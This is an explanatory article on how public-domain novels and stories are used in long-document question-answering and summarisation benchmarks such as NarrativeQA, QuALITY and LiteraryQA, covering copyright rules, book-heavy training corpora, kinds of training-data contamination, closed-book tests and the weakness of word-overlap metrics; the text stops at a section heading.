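# Public-domain fiction in long-form question-answering and summarisation benchmarks, and the risk of training-data contamination

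## Why benchmark builders use old fiction, and how it enters training data

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. People use it to answer questions, write and summarise. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known good answers. Many benchmarks for long documents use novels and short stories. The model receives the text and answers questions about it or summarises it, and the researchers compare its output with what human readers wrote. Much of this fiction is old and in the public domain, which means that anyone may copy and redistribute it because copyright has expired or never applied. The usual source is Project Gutenberg, a volunteer library that offered 79,646 free digital books in October 2026.

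Research groups can legally share novels that are in the public domain, but anyone can also train a model on them. A model trained on *Middlemarch* may be able to answer a question about Dorothea's marriage without using the copy that the test supplies, in which case its score no longer measures reading. Researchers call this contamination, which means that the training data contains material that helps a model answer a test without the ability that the test's builders want to measure.

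### When a novel becomes free

Copyright law is national, so a book can be in the public domain in one country and protected in another. In the United States, copyright in older published works lasts 95 years from publication and expires at the end of the calendar year. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) note in *The Common Pile v0.1*, a paper on a corpus of freely usable text, that the last American books from before 1929 entered the public domain on 1 January 2024. Another year's books have entered it each January since, including those from 1930 in January 2026.

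An older copyright rule put some more recent stories in the public domain. American works published before 1964 had a first term of 28 years, and protection continued only if someone filed for renewal. Publishers generally renewed the copyright in successful novels, but nobody did so for a great many magazine stories, which lost protection after 28 years. This is why Project Gutenberg holds science fiction from the 1950s, and how the builders of QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, found stories that were both free and little known. The rule is awkward to apply because it requires showing that no renewal record exists. The multilingual collection of open text described in *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) excludes works with possibly unrenewed copyrights because its compilers lacked the legal expertise to check them.

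Outside the United States, copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, the term used by most signatories of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. To apply that rule, Langlais and colleagues had to match authors with dates of death in Wikidata, a public database. For many of their European collections, they simply kept titles from before 1884.

Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, published in 1926, entered the public domain in the United States in January 2022. In Britain and most of Europe, it stays in copyright until the end of 2046, 70 years after Christie's death. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026), which uses a collection of 150 novels to study how models summarise, therefore describes its books as public domain under US law. A European group that wanted to repost the collection would have to check its copyright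 status again, author by author.

### What old fiction offers a benchmark builder

The clearest statement of what makes a good test document comes from Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *SQuALITY*, a benchmark of summaries that they commissioned from human readers. They set four criteria:

1. The documents had to be long, because tasks on whole documents are harder than tasks on paragraphs.
2. Each had to support several substantial summaries, so that one expensive reading would yield more than one piece of data.
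3. The licence had to permit easy distribution.
4. An average college-educated speaker of English had to be able to understand the text and to judge with confidence whether a summary of it was correct.

Short science fiction from Project Gutenberg met all four requirements. Wang and colleagues chose stories from the 1930s to the 1970s. Each was 3,000 to 6,000 words long and took their readers 20 to 40 minutes to read.

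Licensing has caused more trouble than any of the other criteria. Several earlier summarisation datasets took their summaries from commercial study guides such as SparkNotes, apparently without a licence. Their builders could not share the data, so they told other researchers to collect it again from the websites. Two groups that do this a year apart may end up with different data, in which case their scores can't be compared. Copyright complaints can also force the removal of a dataset already in wide use. Langlais and colleagues recount how this happened to MATH, a standard test of mathematical problem-solving, on the platform that hosted it. Victorian novels carry no such risk, at least in the United States. Hicke and colleagues add a newer reason to use old fiction, which is that companies build guardrails against handling copyrighted text into their commercial models, and these can interfere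 with tests on protected novels.

Length has become more of an attraction as models' context windows have grown from thousands of tokens to millions. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and tokens are the units it processes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. A SQuALITY story now fills only a small part of the largest windows, but a whole novel still fills a substantial part of one. The 150 novels in *Attention Flows* average 147,173 tokens, and the longest has 488,101, so Hicke and colleagues could use only models with windows above 500,000 tokens.

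Joining news articles together can produce texts this long, but they lack a plot. One common test of long contexts, the "needle in a haystack", hides a short piece of information in a long document, and the model passes if it finds it. Hicke and colleagues argue that this measures retrieval, whereas comprehension requires combining information from distant parts of a text. They point out that novels are among the longest coherent texts that people routinely write and understand. A letter in the third chapter may only make sense in the thirtieth, and a reader has to connect the two to summarise the book. Wang and colleagues tried to use this property by telling their writers to ask questions that need the whole story or several parts of it, and to avoid questions that a single sentence or paragraph could answer.

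Readability matters because people have to judge the summaries, as Wang and colleagues considered automatic scores unreliable. Nearly anyone who has read a short story can tell whether a summary of it has the ending wrong. Scientific abstracts and summaries of patents and government reports are plentiful and probably well written, but few people can tell whether a summary of a patent is right.

### Willing readers

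Benchmark builders also like fiction because people read it for pleasure. There is direct support for this, but not for the claim that people annotate more carefully when they enjoy what they read.

*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and models remember the order of passages in a book. Because it is hard to recruit people to read an entire novel for an experiment, the researchers invited members of Goodreads, an online community of readers, who had just finished *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. They did this in the year the novel, which is about 60,000 words long, entered the public domain. Each participant saw about ten pairs of 50-word passages and said which passage in each pair came first in the book. Participants then answered four simple questions about the plot, to check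 that they had read it. Pink and colleagues kept those who answered at least three correctly and had finished the book within the past 30 days, which left 97 people and 990 judgements. Participants were compensated with a chance to win a bookshop gift card, which averaged out to $12 an hour.

The researchers found about a hundred people who had recently read the novel by choice, but none of them wrote questions or summaries. The survey did not ask whether they had enjoyed the novel, and there was no comparison group of hired readers. The readers' memories were also inexact, little better than chance on passages that lay close together and reliably better only on widely separated ones. Having recently finished a detective novel therefore does not make someone a good source on its details. Wang and colleagues had their writers review one another's summaries and paid the freelancers among them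 bonuses for the highest-ranked ones, rather than relying on enjoyment.

Another drawback of recruiting this way is that it requires a book that many people happen to be reading in the same month. Such a book will be famous, and famous books appear most widely on the web.

The study also bears on the argument from plot. Pink and colleagues gave two versions of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, the full novel followed by the same pairs of passages, and the models showed the human pattern of doing better on passages far apart. Then the researchers shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, which wrecks the story, and tested the models on pairs from the shuffled text. Accuracy hardly changed. The models evidently tracked position in the text and had no need of the plot. A novel makes questions about distant connections possible, but a task does not demand understanding of a plot merely because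 it uses a novel. (The shuffle happens to control for contamination as well, since knowledge of the published order is no help with a scrambled one.)

### From the library to the training corpus

Old fiction has for years been part of pretraining corpora, the large bodies of text on which developers first train models. In 2023, Meeus, Jain and colleagues wrote in *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* that most models had been trained on sources such as Project Gutenberg or Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers want books for much the same reasons as benchmark builders do. Kandpal and colleagues praise books as carefully edited long prose from which a model can learn how a narrative holds together and how distant parts of a text depend on each other. They name three large corpora that include books: the Pile, Dolma and RedPajama.

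Training datasets sometimes take books directly from benchmarks. PG-19 is a collection of Project Gutenberg books, all more than a century old, that researchers have used to benchmark language models. Kandpal and colleagues included Project Gutenberg's English public-domain books in the Common Pile, then added any PG-19 books that were missing.

Copyright has not kept newer novels out of training data. The Pile contained Books3, a set of around 200,000 books from pirate sites, most of them less than 20 years old, and Meeus and colleagues report that developers trained Meta's first LLaMA model and BloombergGPT on it. Lawsuits followed, and the original copy of Books3 was removed after a copyright complaint. Such disputes push developers towards older books. *AI Chatbots Need More Books to Learn From* (Price, 2025) excerpts an Associated Press story in which a deputy general counsel at Microsoft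 calls it "a prudent decision to start with public domain data", because it is less controversial than work still under copyright.

Libraries and open-data groups have since made the older books much easier to get. The Common Pile holds about eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, three of which consist largely of general public-domain books. Common Corpus holds about two trillion tokens, including old books and newspapers in many languages. Harvard released a third large collection in June 2025. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes its nearly one million volumes, which Google had scanned from the university's library. About 60 per cent of the full scanned collection dates from 1820 to 1920, when the long novel was at its height.

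| Collection | Part | Volumes or texts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | Project Gutenberg | 71,810 | 26.2 GB |
| Common Pile | US books from before 1929 | 137,127 | 73.8 GB |
| Common Pile | Library of Congress books | 135,500 | 47.8 GB |
| Common Corpus | US public-domain books | not stated | 82.2 billion tokens |
| Common Corpus | Library of Congress books | about 140,000 | 10.6 billion tokens |
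| Institutional Books | Public-domain volumes from Harvard | 983,004 | 242 billion tokens |

These figures include books of every kind, so they are not counts of novels. Law, science and philosophy make up much of the Harvard collection. The collections also overlap, so adding the rows together would count some books more than once. The figures do show roughly how many old books a developer can now obtain without scanning them.

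Cargnelutti and colleagues recommend their collection for both training and evaluating models on long texts. Most of its volumes are longer than 100,000 tokens. If some groups train on the collection and others build tests from it, models could be tested on books they were trained on. On its *Institutional Books 1.0* page, the Institutional Data Initiative forbids redistribution and commercial use, and asks companies that want to train on the data to get in touch first, although the books themselves are in the public domain. A benchmark builder who wants to share a novel is therefore better off using the Gutenberg copy, if there is one.

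The new collections also make obscurity a weaker defence against contamination than it was for earlier benchmark builders. Langlais and colleagues compared Common Corpus with the thousand largest web domains in FineWeb, a widely used corpus of web pages, and found that fewer than 2 per cent of pages overlapped. Much of what libraries have scanned was evidently not reaching models through the ordinary web. A forgotten three-volume novel that web crawlers missed may now be in a ready-made training corpus. A model may still not remember much of it, because scans contain errors and developers do not always use all the text available. Kandpal and colleagues, for example, trained their model, Comma, on each Gutenberg book once and used only a quarter of the Library of Congress text.

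*AI companies are buying up old books* (Toohey, 2026) relays a 404 Media report that AI companies are buying printed books from before 2022, a thousand to a million at a time, to get prose not written by AI. "Old" here means from before AI-generated text became widespread, so this route brings in copyrighted novels as well as classics.

For most commercial models, outsiders cannot look up whether a given novel was in the training data. OpenAI published nothing about the data behind GPT-4, and Meta described the data for its first LLaMA model but not for the second. Meeus and colleagues tried to infer whether a model had seen a book from the model's behaviour. They fed whole books to OpenLLaMA, an open model with known training data, recorded the probability it gave to each actual next token, and trained a classifier to tell seen books from unseen ones. The unseen books were ones that Project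 Gutenberg had added after the training data was collected. The classifier scored 0.856 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the researchers warn in a footnote that the result may come from a difference between the two groups of books. If the later additions differed in period or style, a classifier could separate them without detecting any memory of the books. *Speak, Memory*, another study from 2023, tested more directly which novels GPT-4 recognised.

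### Three kinds of contamination

Contamination can come from the story itself, from what people have written about it, or from the benchmark. For example, a model asked who killed Roger Ackroyd in Agatha Christie's novel could have learned from any of these sources that it was Dr Sheppard, the narrator.

*Source-text contamination* means that the novel itself was in the training data. If the murderer confesses at the end of the book, a model that retained enough of those pages can name the murderer. Project Gutenberg has well over 70,000 books, and there are further copies elsewhere on the web, so people who worry about old fiction usually have this kind of contamination in mind.

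*Commentary contamination* comes from summaries, study guides, reviews and discussion. Critics have argued for a century about whether Christie's trick was fair, and they can hardly do so without naming Sheppard. A model could learn the answer from them without being trained on any of the novel. For questions about the main plot this may well be the larger danger, because commentary states in one sentence what the novel takes 60,000 words to reveal, and because developers often give reference works extra weight. In the main phase of training Comma, for example, Kandpal and colleagues used Wikipedia and its sister sites six times and Project Gutenberg once, which came to 86.1 billion tokens from the wikis and 5 billion from Gutenberg. In a short final phase on high-quality text, they used some of the wikis again and left Gutenberg out. Only a small part of Wikipedia concerns novels, but its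 plot summaries were repeated along with the rest.

*Test-item contamination* occurs when a benchmark's own questions, answers or reference summaries (those that researchers treat as correct and compare with the model's) enter the training data. If a public file containing the line "Who killed Roger Ackroyd? Dr Sheppard" ends up in a corpus, the model can learn the question and answer verbatim. Kandpal and colleagues deliberately included collections of question-answering and summarisation tasks, with material from the datasets SQuAD and HotpotQA, so that models would learn the format early. Such datasets usually have a portion meant for training, which is legitimate to use. The risk comes from copies that also include the test portion. Newly written answers give temporary protection. The summaries by Wang and colleagues, for example, were not on the web until the team released them there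 under an open licence.

A benchmark can be contaminated even if its questions are new. A newly written question about *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* is not yet in any training corpus, but the novel and a century of commentary are, and a model can use them to answer it.

### The closed-book test

The simplest check for contamination is the closed-book test, in which researchers ask a model the benchmark's questions without giving it the text and count how many it answers correctly. If a model can correctly answer "Dr Sheppard" to a question about *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* without being given the novel, it did not need the text to answer, and a benchmark full of such questions reveals little about how well models read.

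A correct closed-book answer does not show where the answer came from. It may come from the novel, the commentary, a leaked answer file or a guess. Blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time on a multiple-choice question with four options, and a model trained on detective fiction might pick the narrator as the culprit based on the conventions of the genre. Nor does a correct answer show that the model would ignore the text if it were supplied. A wrong answer does not rule out contamination either, because a few pages of the novel might elicit a memorised ending that the question alone did not.

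Hicke and colleagues ran something close to a closed-book test for summaries. Nine models summarised each of the 150 novels, sometimes with the full text and sometimes with only the title and author, because the researchers expected that books this old were in the training data. They then used BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100, to measure how much of each summary's wording overlapped with the Wikipedia summary of the same novel. The models averaged 4.19 with the text and 3.62 with only the title and author, so by this measure they came nearly as close to the human summary without the book as with it. Human summaries of two different novels scored 1.23 against each other. All the scores are low, so the models were not reciting Wikipedia, and shared character names alone would raise a score somewhat. But the summaries written without the text were much shorter, at 477 tokens against 763, and mentioned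 fewer people and places per hundred words.

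## NarrativeQA: questions written from Wikipedia plot summaries

NarrativeQA is the most established benchmark of questions about whole books, and every question in it comes from a Wikipedia plot summary. Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues at DeepMind and the University of Oxford introduced it in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (2017), five years before ChatGPT. In most reading tests of the time, annotators had written questions from a short passage, and a program could find the answers by matching words in the question to a single sentence. The team wanted questions that a reader could answer only by combining information from across a story. They weren't worried that a program might have memorised the story.

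### How the annotators worked

The team collected books from Project Gutenberg and film scripts from the web, and matched them by title to plot summaries on Wikipedia. Annotators checked the matches, since a novel and its film adaptation often share a title. This produced 1,567 stories, about half of them books, though counts elsewhere in the paper add up to 1,572. Many more stories were available than summaries to match them.

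Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each read a summary, but not the story itself, and wrote ten questions with answers. Their instructions were to imagine they were testing students who had read the full story but not the summary. They had to use their own words, and the annotation page blocked copying. Each summary received about 30 questions. Annotators then answered the questions a second time from the same summary, which gave each question two reference answers to compare with a model's answer. They judged only 2.3 per cent of the questions unanswerable.

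Writing questions from summaries greatly reduced the reading required. A story averages about 60,000 tokens and a summary about 650. At 250 words a minute, three people would need nearly 19,000 hours in total to each read every story, compared with about 200 hours for the summaries.

Writing questions from summaries also discouraged questions tied to one passage. Someone working from the full text can turn a single sentence into a question, but a sentence in a summary may condense several chapters, and its wording differs from the original. For example, the summary of *Ghostbusters II* mentions that Dana has had a son, Oscar, and an annotator asked how the two are related. In the script's opening scene, a man makes faces at a baby called Oscar and compliments Dana on her good-looking kid, so a reader has to infer the relationship from the dialogue. Kočiský and colleagues reported that few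 questions merely paraphrased a sentence of the story, but their check was small and covered three films and no books.

### What the dataset contains

NarrativeQA has 46,765 questions, of which 10,557 are in the test set. The books in the test set average 70,619 words and the film scripts 29,963, according to *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024). The longest book has 343,910 words.

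The answers are short, averaging 4.7 tokens. About 38 per cent of the questions begin with "what" and 23 per cent with "who", while fewer than 10 per cent begin with "why". But a question's first word can make it look simpler than it is. In *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2021) sorted 1,000 questions by what a reader has to understand and found that about three quarters concerned events, which also make up most of a plot summary. About 41 per cent concerned a relation between events, such as what a character had vowed to come back and do.

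The benchmark has two settings. In the summary setting, the model receives the Wikipedia summary and the question. In the full-story setting, it receives the book or script instead of the summary. Results from the summary setting don't measure how well a model reads long texts, although both settings are called NarrativeQA. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, used only the summaries, with one question per summary.

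No model in 2017 could process a whole novel, so for the full-story setting Kočiský and colleagues used retrieval, searching the text for relevant passages and giving the model only those. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording, reported here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| System in 2017 | Summary setting | Full-story setting |
|---|---|---|
| Model given only the question | 13.15 | 13.15 |
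| Attention Sum Reader | 22.26 | 14.02 |
| Span prediction model | 36.30 | 6.22 |
| Second human answer, written from the summary | 57.02 | not measured |

With passages from the full story, the better of the two reading models barely beat a model given none of the story. That model had learned from the training questions what sort of phrase tends to answer what sort of question, and had no memory of the stories. The researchers had also replaced the names of characters and places with shuffled markers, which would have made outside knowledge hard to use. By 2021, Mou and colleagues had reached 29.21 with a newer language model and better retrieval, and 16.83 with a model given only the question.

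### Why a public summary gives the answers away

Mou and colleagues describe the full-story setting as one that assumes "that the summaries do not exist". In 2017, researchers could meet this assumption just by leaving the summaries out of the input. That was no longer enough once developers began to train models on Wikipedia.

One of the original examples comes from *Armageddon 2419 A.D.*, a science-fiction story in which Anthony Rogers sleeps for almost five centuries:

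1. Wikipedia's plot summary stated that Rogers slept for 492 years and woke in 2419.
2. An annotator read this and wrote a question asking in what year Rogers awoke, with the answer 2419.
3. A developer trained a language model on Wikipedia, including the summary.
4. A researcher now gives the model the full story and the question. The model answers 2419.

The model's answer may have come from the passage in which Rogers accounts for the years of his life, or from a memorised summary, without the model having memorised any of the story. The model could even have guessed this answer from the title. Answering from a memorised summary is commentary contamination, which is possible for every story in the dataset because Kočiský and colleagues included only stories that had a Wikipedia summary.

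The other two kinds of contamination are also likely. The books come from Project Gutenberg, and DeepMind put the summaries, questions and answers online together. *Long-Span Question-Answering* (Bohnet, Swersky and colleagues, 2024) says that modern models' training data almost certainly contains public question-answering datasets like NarrativeQA.

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a rival benchmark, raised the problem early. It objected that NarrativeQA's sources are usually famous, so large models' training data contains a great deal of analysis and discussion of them. It also criticised the short answers, the scarcity of "why" questions and the difficulty of grading free text. "Usually famous" is a little strong, since the test set includes *Lisbeth Longfrock*, a Norwegian children's story by Hans Aanrud, as well as *Tarzan of the Apes* and *The Call of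 the Wild*. But the objection doesn't depend on fame, because even the obscure stories have a public summary containing the answers.

A novel's fame probably affects how much of it a model remembers. Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 1.5 Pro write roughly a thousand questions on each of two old novels, Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables* and Mayne Reid's little-known *The Wild Huntress*. Without the text, Gemini answered 87.7 per cent of the questions on Hugo correctly and 27.3 per cent of those on Reid. With the full text, it reached 92.2 and 90.0 per cent. The two novels did not test reading equally well, despite the similar scores with the text, because the text added less than five points on *Les Misérables* and more than 60 on *The Wild Huntress*. The same model wrote the questions, answered them and graded the answers, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but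 this seems unlikely to explain the 60-point gap between the novels without the text.

In *LongBench*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023) put 200 NarrativeQA questions to three models, with and without the stories, and scored the answers by F1, another measure of shared words. The models scored between 4.7 and 8.9 out of 100 without the text, and between 18.7 and 23.6 with it. A low score without the text does not show that a model has forgotten the plot, because the models were given only the question. Few people who had read Joseph Conrad's "Youth" could say why a new crew comes from Liverpool without knowing which story the question is about. The scores with the text do not show careful reading either. Llama 2, which scored 18.7, had room for about 4,000 tokens, while the stories averaged more than 18,000 words, so it received only the beginning and end of a typical one.

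### LiteraryQA and the errors in the test set

Wikipedia summaries contain mistakes, and annotators who never saw the stories could not spot them. When Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini the full text for 500 of the test questions, about 65 per cent of its answers matched a reference answer. A manual check showed that in many of the other cases the reference answer was wrong and the story supported the model's answer.

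In *LiteraryQA*, Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025) tried to repair the test set. They dropped the film scripts, which accounted for about half of the questions, and checked the 177 books by hand. Eight books did not match their summaries, so their questions were about a different work. Another 20 were plays, and 11 were not narratives. Removing these 39 left 138 books and 4,223 questions. They also removed web formatting, Project Gutenberg's headers and legal notices from the texts, which shortened them by about 3,000 tokens on average.

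They then had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, look for faulty questions and answers and rewrite them. It changed 38 per cent of the items, though many of the changes only rephrased acceptable text. One question about the Conrad story asked why a new *ship* came from Liverpool, where the summary mentions a new crew. Another asked how Zuleika, the heroine of Max Beerbohm's *Zuleika Dobson*, chooses to leave Oxford. One of its two reference answers was "All of the undergraduate students", which Claude replaced with an answer about a special train to Cambridge.

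Two of the researchers checked a sample from 20 books. They accepted at least 95 per cent of Claude's corrections when it had changed only the question or only the answers, but 65 per cent when it had changed both. The team therefore discarded all 308 items in which both had changed. It also removed 130 duplicates, which left 3,785 questions.

### Word overlap and short answers

Bonomo and colleagues also tested the scoring, which matters a great deal when the correct answer is only a few words long. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer, with recall *R*, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's:

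F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The reference answer to the question about Oscar and Dana is "her son". If a model correctly answers "He is her child", it matches one of the two reference words, and only one of its own four words is a match, so *P* is 1/4, *R* is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33. The wrong answer "her brother" scores higher, at 0.5. ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of shared words in the same order, gives the same result here. The human score of 57 in 2017 was an early sign of this problem, because it came from comparing two people's answers to the same questions about the same summaries.

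To see how much this matters, two of the researchers graded seven models' answers to 500 questions from each version of the dataset, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then compared how these grades ranked the models with how automatic measures ranked them. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

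On LiteraryQA, F1 and ROUGE-L both scored 0.06, little better than chance at predicting which of two models people would prefer. On the original questions, they scored 0.03. METEOR, which also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word, reached 0.44 on LiteraryQA. Model judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers, scored between 0.33 and 0.45 when they saw only the reference answers, and between 0.52 and 0.69 when they also saw the book's summary. The best result, 0.69, came from Prometheus 2, a small open model trained for grading. The ranking covers only seven models and the margins of error are wide, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 0.98 for that best result. Still, the intervals for F1 and ROUGE-L include zero, so there is little reason to trust these two metrics. Researchers continue to use them. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), for example,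 scores NarrativeQA answers with ROUGE-L.

### What the models scored, with and without the books

Bonomo and colleagues ran a closed-book test, in which the models received only the title of the work, and compared it with giving them the full text or the Wikipedia summary. Prometheus 2 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows these grades next to the ROUGE-L scores for answers based on the full text, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

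| Model | ROUGE-L, full text | Judge, title only | Judge, full text | Judge, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.390 | 1.81 | 2.98 | 4.17 |
| NExtLong 8B | 0.416 | 1.68 | 2.84 | 4.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.312 | 1.61 | 2.84 | 3.98 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.337 | 1.59 | 3.15 | 4.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.330 | 1.89 | 3.12 | 4.11 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.253 | not reported | 3.30 | not reported |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.230 | not reported | 2.86 | not reported |

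Among the models, NExtLong has the best ROUGE-L score but the judge's lowest grade for answers based on the full text. Claude 3.5 Haiku has the highest grade and the second-lowest ROUGE-L score.

The closed-book grades are low but above the minimum of 1. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from memory and how much from lucky guesses or lenient grading. The models in this comparison are also small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and date from 2024 or early 2025. The results are therefore a poor guide to what the much stronger models of 2026 have memorised. *NovelQA* (2024) found considerably more knowledge in GPT-4 in another closed-book test, on well-known novels.

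All five models scored about a point higher with a summary, typically under 500 words, than with the whole book. This is a problem for a test of reading, because a model that had perfectly memorised Wikipedia could outscore one using the full novel. The small models evidently had not memorised the summaries that well, but a larger one might.

*LitSeg* (2026) describes a method of dividing novels at turns in the plot before retrieval. Its best answer accuracy on LiteraryQA was 0.450, against 0.438 for the best competing method. Questions that the model could answer without any passages could easily obscure a gain this small.

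### Why cleaning leaves the contamination in place

Wrong reference answers lower a model's score, while contamination raises it, so the two can cancel out. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions by reading and another 10 from its memory of Wikipedia summaries. If one reference answer in seven is wrong, 10 of its 70 correct answers are marked wrong and it scores 60, which matches its reading ability. Correcting the reference answers raises the score to 70, which is an accurate count of correct answers but overstates how well the model reads.

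The repairs may even have slightly increased the advantage of a model that remembers the summaries from training. Claude checked the questions against the Wikipedia summaries, not the novels, and its guidelines ruled out any answer that contradicted the summary or went beyond it. Where a summary misreports the novel, as Bohnet and colleagues found in many cases, the error remains, and a model that remembers the summary gets credit for repeating it. Model judges that see the summary have the same weakness. They are better than F1 at recognising a correct answer in unfamiliar words, but they can't determine whether the answer came from the book.

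Using a language model for the repairs may also have biased the scores. On the same 138 books, Claude 3.5 Haiku's ROUGE-L score rose from 0.217 with the original questions and answers to 0.253 with the corrected ones, while Gemini's went from 0.229 to 0.230. Claude wrote the corrections, so some of its gain may come from having its answers scored against its own phrasing.

Removing the contamination would require different books or different questions, and some of the same researchers have since tried both in Italian. *INDAQA2* (Gioffré, Moroni and colleagues, 2026) keeps 362 works with questions based on Wikipedia summaries and adds 99 mostly lesser-known works without such summaries, for which a language model wrote questions from passages of the text. When Llama 3.1 8B was given whole books instead of the first 10,000 words, its METEOR score rose by about 5 points on the summary questions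 and about 16 on the main set of passage questions. The smaller gain would be expected if models could answer more of the summary questions without reading on. But the 362 works are also less than half as long on average as the added ones, so the first 10,000 words cover more of each.

Nearly nine in ten of the new questions each come from a single passage of 20 sentences. Kočiský and colleagues had used summaries to avoid this kind of question. If nobody has summarised a story, a person or a model has to read all of it to write questions about the whole.

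## QuALITY: little-known stories and questions written by full readers

In 2021, Pang and colleagues at New York University released QuALITY, short for "Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!". They paid people to read each text in full before writing questions about it. The questions don't come from public plot summaries, and most of the stories are obscure. Every question is multiple choice, so nobody has to compare a model's wording with a reference answer, but a model can score well above chance without reading the text or remembering it.

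### How the writers worked

QuALITY has 381 texts. Of these, 285 come from Project Gutenberg and are mostly science fiction with unrenewed copyrights. Another 66 are articles from the online magazine *Slate*, and the remaining 30 are other non-fiction. The texts average 5,159 tokens, far shorter than a novel.

Pang and colleagues set a limit of 6,000 words, and about 40 per cent of the Gutenberg texts were well over it, so they shortened these at a sensible place. Some of the questions ask readers to predict what will happen next to a character. If the story had been cut, a model that remembered all of it from its training data would have an advantage over a careful human reader who had seen only the shortened text.

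The question writers were 22 freelancers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. For each text, two writers each wrote ten questions with four answer options. The instructions suggested asking about motives, causes, the lesson of a story, or what would have happened if a character had chosen differently. Writers could skip a text they found "much too boring". They earned $12.50 per text, plus $1.20 for each question that careful readers could answer and hurried ones could not. On average, they earned the bonus on about four questions in ten.

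About a quarter of QuALITY's questions are "why" questions, a far larger share than in NarrativeQA. When the researchers sorted 500 sampled questions by the reasoning involved, the largest groups concerned how best to describe someone or something, why something happened, and what a passage implied or symbolised.

The team also tried transcripts of everyday conversations, but gave up after 12. The writers complained that it was very difficult to write hard questions about short, ordinary talk with no plot twists. This modestly supports the view that fiction makes good test material.

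### Careful readers and hurried ones

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then checked the questions in two ways. In the untimed validation, a worker read the whole text and answered all 20 questions, which took 50 to 60 minutes. Three workers answered each question in the training portion, and five answered each question in the development and test portions. They also noted whether the question had a single best answer, how much of the text it required, and which wrong option was the most tempting. The correct answer was the one chosen by a majority of the workers and the writer. Pang and colleagues dropped questions that had no majority answer or that most workers found ambiguous, which left 6,737 of the 7,620 questions.

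The speed validation tested whether someone could find the answer without properly reading the text:

1. A worker read the question and its four options, with no time limit and no access to the text.
2. The text appeared for 40 seconds, during which the worker could skim it or search for keywords.
3. The text disappeared, and the worker had five more seconds to choose an answer.

Five workers attempted each question. The HARD subset consists of the questions that most of them got wrong, 3,360 in all, or almost exactly half of the dataset. A keyword search might well answer a question about how many caves two characters had travelled through before their crash, but it is much less help with one about how a character named Meredith feels about the rest of her crew.

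HARD mostly means that an answer is difficult to find quickly, and a HARD question doesn't necessarily require the whole story. Careful readers judged that a HARD question required at least a third of the text 26 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the other questions, though they often disagreed with one another. Questions written later in the project had to be more difficult to count as HARD, because the hurried workers' accuracy rose from 39.5 per cent in the first round to 58.4 per cent in the last.

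The HARD share was higher for fiction than for non-fiction, at 54.7 per cent for the Gutenberg stories, 40.0 per cent for *Slate* and 26.2 per cent for the other non-fiction. Plots may be harder to skim than arguments, but there are at least two other possible reasons. The stories are generally longer than the *Slate* articles, so workers could skim a smaller share of them in 40 seconds. Workers may also have already known some of the non-fiction answers, whereas they would have no such knowledge of the characters in a forgotten story. For example, a film fan could know that Meryl Streep learned to play the violin for a film role, which is the answer to one of the non-fiction questions.

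All this cost $9.10 per question, including the money spent on discarded questions, or about $61,000 in total. The same method would be far more expensive for whole books, because every writer and untimed worker would have to read the book, and a novel is often more than ten times as long as a QuALITY text.

### Scores since 2021

To measure human accuracy, Pang and colleagues gave 367 questions to new workers, three per question, and took the majority answer. This was correct for 93.5 per cent of all the questions and 89.1 per cent of the HARD ones. The best model in 2021, DeBERTaV3-large, reached 55.4 per cent. It accepted only short inputs, so the researchers used retrieval to select about 300 words of each text for it.

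The official leaderboard kept by Pang and colleagues shows how quickly models improved. All scores in the table are percentages on the test set.

| Date | System | All questions | HARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | DeBERTaV3-large, question and options only | 43.3 | 38.2 |
| December 2021 | DeBERTaV3-large with retrieval | 55.4 | 46.1 |
| May 2022 | CoLISA, a refinement of the same approach | 62.3 | 54.7 |
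| June 2023 | GPT-4 with RAPTOR, a retrieval method | 82.6 | 76.2 |
| January 2024 | GPT-3.5 with a longer context window | 74.7 | 64.3 |
| September 2024 | GPT-4o with RAPTOR | 83.1 | 77.3 |
| | Human readers | 93.5 | 89.1 |

The leaderboard was last updated in September 2024, so it has no scores for the much stronger models of 2025 and 2026. Even the 2024 models could do somewhat better than their scores in the table if given the full text. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, measured GPT-4's accuracy at 86.1 per cent on the training and development questions.

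### What a model can guess from the options

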